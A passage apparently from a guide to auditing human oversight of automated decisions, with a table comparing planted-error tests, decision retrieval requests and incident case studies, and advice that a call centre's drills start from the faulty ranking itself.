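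| Planted errors in live work | High for everyday work | Moderate to set up, then low | High | Overseers catch a known share of these kinds of error at normal workload |
| Request for a past decision | High | Low | High | The organisation can retrieve and explain decisions like those sampled |
| Case-based test of a real incident | Complete | High | None | The arrangement worked once, in those circumstances |

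Two methods can give different results without either being wrong. The call centre could pass every drill and still be slow to stop a real failure, because its drills start only when the doctor phones. The next drill should therefore start with the faulty ranking and include no call from the doctor.
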